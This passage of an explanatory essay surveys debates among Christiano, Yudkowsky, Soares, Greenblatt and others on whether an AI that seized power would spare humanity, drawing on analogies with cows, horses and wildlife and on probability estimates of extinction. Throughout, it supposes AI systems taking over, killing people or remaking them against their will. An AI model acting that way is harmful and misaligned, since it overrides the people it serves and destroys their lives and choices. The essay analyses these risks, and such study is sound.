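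Suppose this AI could reach $10^{20}$ stars, and that keeping people alive would delay it enough to lose a billionth of them. That would be 100 billion stars, far more than the eight million it would give up to spare people, so it would kill everyone. Christiano's figures are fractions, so they are reassuring only if the AI would give up some fraction of everything it could have, rather than a fixed number of stars.

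### Whether a messy mind would care slightly

Christiano's main evidence that AIs might care a little is that people do. He thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on respecting the wishes of weaker creatures. Anyone confident that an AI would not spend even a trillionth must expect it to be at least a million times less kind than humans, the only highly intelligent minds we have seen. Kindness evolved in people without any deliberate effort, so it seems odd to say that an AI could be kind only if its developers did everything right.

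He also argues that a messy mind, with many unrelated preferences, is more likely to have at least one that is kind. If an AI had 1,000 independent preferences, each with a 0.1% chance of being a concern for the people around it, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one was. Training would also do little to remove a concern that used only a trillionth of the AI's resources.

Yudkowsky had used almost the same reasoning to reach a gloomier conclusion, that a goal with a hundred parts would probably include at least one unbounded part. The two arguments are compatible, because one mind could have both an unbounded desire and a slight concern for people. Such an AI would take nearly everything and leave people a little sunlight. Both arguments depend on the parts being independent. If training lacks whatever makes AIs kind, an AI with a thousand preferences is no more likely to be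 kind than one with ten.

Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to particular facts about our history. These include the sympathy and exchange of favours described earlier, and our ancestors' inability to keep exact track of who was related to whom. He thinks so many accidents are unlikely to recur in an AI. But Christiano argues that if ten separate things tend to make a mind kind, kindness looks less like a fluke, and a different mind will probably have some other things that make it kind. For example, AIs learn from the writing of people who are mostly kind, and developers reward them for at least seeming kind.

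He did find one of Yudkowsky's arguments compelling. Natural selection shaped people's motives while they were still fairly stupid, but developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If kindness often lowered the AI's score, training would eventually remove it. The outcome therefore depends on what developers reward, much as it did in the experiments on language models. Those models' generosity in the dictator game is some evidence against zero concern.

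*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing might give an AI a little concern for people, about as much as we would have for a newly discovered civilisation of intelligent octopuses. We probably wouldn't want to let the octopuses die out when we could easily prevent it. If an AI had that much concern for us, we would survive but have no say over most of the future.

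The commenter with the stars thought this was very unlikely, because an AI probably wouldn't have seized power if developers had managed to give it a concern for people that still worked in a superintelligence. He put the chance of such concern after a takeover at about 1%. But it takes much more concern to give up the universe than to give up a billionth of it, so an AI that cared too little to refrain from seizing power could still care enough to spare people. The commenter is right that the two are related, since the same mistakes in training could prevent both.

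### Respecting people or remaking them

Soares accepted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on fulfilling people's preferences in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubted that an AI that cared slightly about people would care in that way. He said he might spend $5 to satisfy all the preferences of every fish, but not if he could spend the same $5 on helping them become creatures that understood friendship, because his concern for fish is mixed with his other values.

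Christiano answered that most people who wanted to help some creatures would try something else if they found that the creatures hated the plan. People often show concern by leaving others to run their own lives. He thought an AI could work out that humans don't want to die without having a perfect theory of what they want.

Soares replied that the danger was subtler. An AI might grant people's wishes one at a time, and they might agree to every step yet end up as something they would have rejected at the start. He compared this to letting teenagers commit themselves permanently to whatever philosophy they hold. Still, the exchange moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI would keep people and change them in some direction it preferred, rather than kill them.

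Yudkowsky and Soares expanded this argument in If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025). They distinguish two things that both sound like "caring a little". One is an AI with the full set of human values at a very low weight, which might well give people a small but good future. The other is an AI with a few values that partly resemble ours, which they think much more likely. They list some of the ways such an AI might help:

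- It grants every wish within a small budget of energy, until someone wishes for humanity's destruction.
- It enforces the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It counts all animals nearly equally and builds a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous kind.
- It copies everyone's brain into a simulation and leaves them alone, and the first person to master the system rules it until the stars die out.

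They say these are illustrations, not predictions. In several of them people are still alive, so they don't support the book's title. But they show that needing few resources to keep people alive favours remaking them as well as sparing them. Suppose an AI values people as they are at $v$, would value an altered version slightly more, at $v + d$, and loses $k$ by overriding their objections. If both versions take the same resources to keep, it leaves people as they are only if $k$ is larger than $d$. Both numbers might be tiny, and we can't infer which is larger from the fact that the AI has ample resources to keep either version.

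Christiano in effect expects $k$ to be larger, because he thinks the natural form of concern includes attention to what others want. Another commenter on Soares's 2023 post suggested that an AI might pick up a respect for other creatures' boundaries. Such an AI would not want to create humans if there were none, but it would avoid violating the boundaries of those who already existed. Replying to a comment that begins *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"*, Greenblatt similarly writes that even people who judge most things by their consequences probably wouldn't kill everyone on earth to gain one more galaxy. This restraint is more like one of the absolute duties of Barrington's agent than a preference about how matter is arranged.

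Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that any concern an AI had for people would survive long reflection. He compared it to ancient people's concern for the gods in the sky. Their descendants stopped thinking that "god" was a useful way to describe anything they cared about, without ever deciding to be cruel to the gods. An AI might similarly stop finding "what existing people want" a meaningful idea.

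The comparison is awkward for him, because Christiano had used respect for gods as an example of something people will still spend resources on. People also stopped believing in the gods because they found no evidence of them, whereas an AI would have plenty of evidence that people exist. Greenblatt thought it implausible that most humans, however long they reflected, would choose to kill people who wanted to go on living. But his claim is about humans, and an AI's ideas could change in other ways.

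### Cows, horses and wildlife

People on both sides argue from how humans treat animals. One hopeful comparison is that people have not killed all the cows. Soares answered that cows survive because nobody can yet turn their matter into something more useful, and that their number might collapse if laboratories learned to grow cheap meat. People keep most cows to use them, so cows are poor evidence that the strong will spare the weak.

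Christiano used cows to make a different point, that people care a little about what cows themselves want and won't kill them for an arbitrarily small gain. Someone objected that people spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them. That is true, but meat, milk and cheese matter a good deal to the people who buy them. The way people treat cows is therefore evidence that a strong desire outweighs slight concern, but not that a gain of a billionth of a fortune would outweigh it too.

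Soares also used the example of horses, observing that most of those left after cars replaced them are kept because people like them. He argued that people would be safe only if an AI liked having them around more than whatever it could make out of them. But a horse was expensive to feed for someone who made a living carting goods, while feeding humanity would take almost none of a superintelligence's resources. The example would test Christiano's claim only if we knew whether a carter would have kept his old horse had it cost him a fraction of a penny.

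Wildlife seems a closer comparison, because people protect some wild animals that are of no use to them. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this protection is selective. Many people campaign for pandas, but hardly anyone noticed the decline of the giant earwig or the gastric-brooding frog. Some people would happily eradicate malaria-carrying mosquitoes. With good enough technology, they might also alter the screwworm fly, whose larvae eat living animals, so that it numbed its victims or laid its eggs in plants. An AI with a similar urge to preserve nature might keep people but remove their loneliness or their music.

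This is a good argument against relying on a general urge to preserve things, but a weaker prediction of how an AI would treat people, because a screwworm fly can't explain what it wants or refuse an offer. People find it much easier to override the interests of creatures that can't object. Many people would readily change a fly but would never rewire a neighbour's brain to make him better company. An AI with human-like concern might make the same distinction, but an AI's concern might not be human-like.

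### When sparing people is expensive

Christiano did not think people would be safe. In 2023, he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, but he thought total indifference was a less likely cause than any of three others:

- AIs at war with one another might have to grab resources or expand at full speed. A few days' delay costs AIs as a whole almost nothing, but it could cost one of them the war. He thought this was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.
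- A fairly weak AI might kill many people while taking over, for example by carrying out threats, or because it couldn't otherwise be sure of keeping control.
- An AI might want something incompatible with human life. It might want to turn the earth in particular into a data centre, be too impatient to wait a month, or simply dislike people.

In the first two cases an AI might kill people despite caring about them slightly, because sparing them would take more than a billionth of its resources. Soares didn't expect long wars between AIs, since he thought a single AI could probably gain a decisive lead quickly. Others worried that competition would gradually eliminate any AI that used resources to help people. Greenblatt replied that an AI could wait to help until it was secure, though he accepted that this might fail if rivals were heating the oceans and people needed huge shelters immediately.

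In his 2025 post, he tries to combine these considerations into one estimate. He gives an 85% chance that AIs which had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either from their own concern or through the kinds of trade and simulation described earlier. He gives a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough. This allows for impatience, races between AIs, and the possibility that an AI would never get round to acting on the motive. People and organisations hardly ever act on very minor wishes unrelated to their other work, even when doing so would take very little effort. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

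Allowing for AIs that care more than slightly or don't want to expand quickly, Greenblatt puts the chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity at about 25%. He adds smaller amounts for AIs that actively want people dead, and expects that the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of people if industry didn't kill everyone. In total, he estimates a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is

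$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

Greenblatt counts drastically altering someone against their will as killing them, so his figure includes some of the futures that worry Soares. He calls the post low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, and the inputs are guesses. If the chance of a small motive were 15% instead of 85%, the 70% would fall to 12%. The commenter who wrote about the stars would put that chance at 15% at most. Another respondent accepted some of Greenblatt's approach but put the expected share of deaths at about 89%, partly because an AI might not calculate costs so calmly. For example, it might discover something in physics that upset its whole picture of the world and made it turn on people.

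Yudkowsky and Soares remain much more pessimistic than Greenblatt. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, though they don't claim to be certain. They compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might just save him.

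Greenblatt doesn't think the difference between 25% and 90% should change what people do, because a takeover would be a disaster either way. Soares said in 2023 that he gave these questions little thought because he cared most about what happens to the rest of the universe. A commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed, so anyone who tells them this will almost certainly happen should have good evidence.
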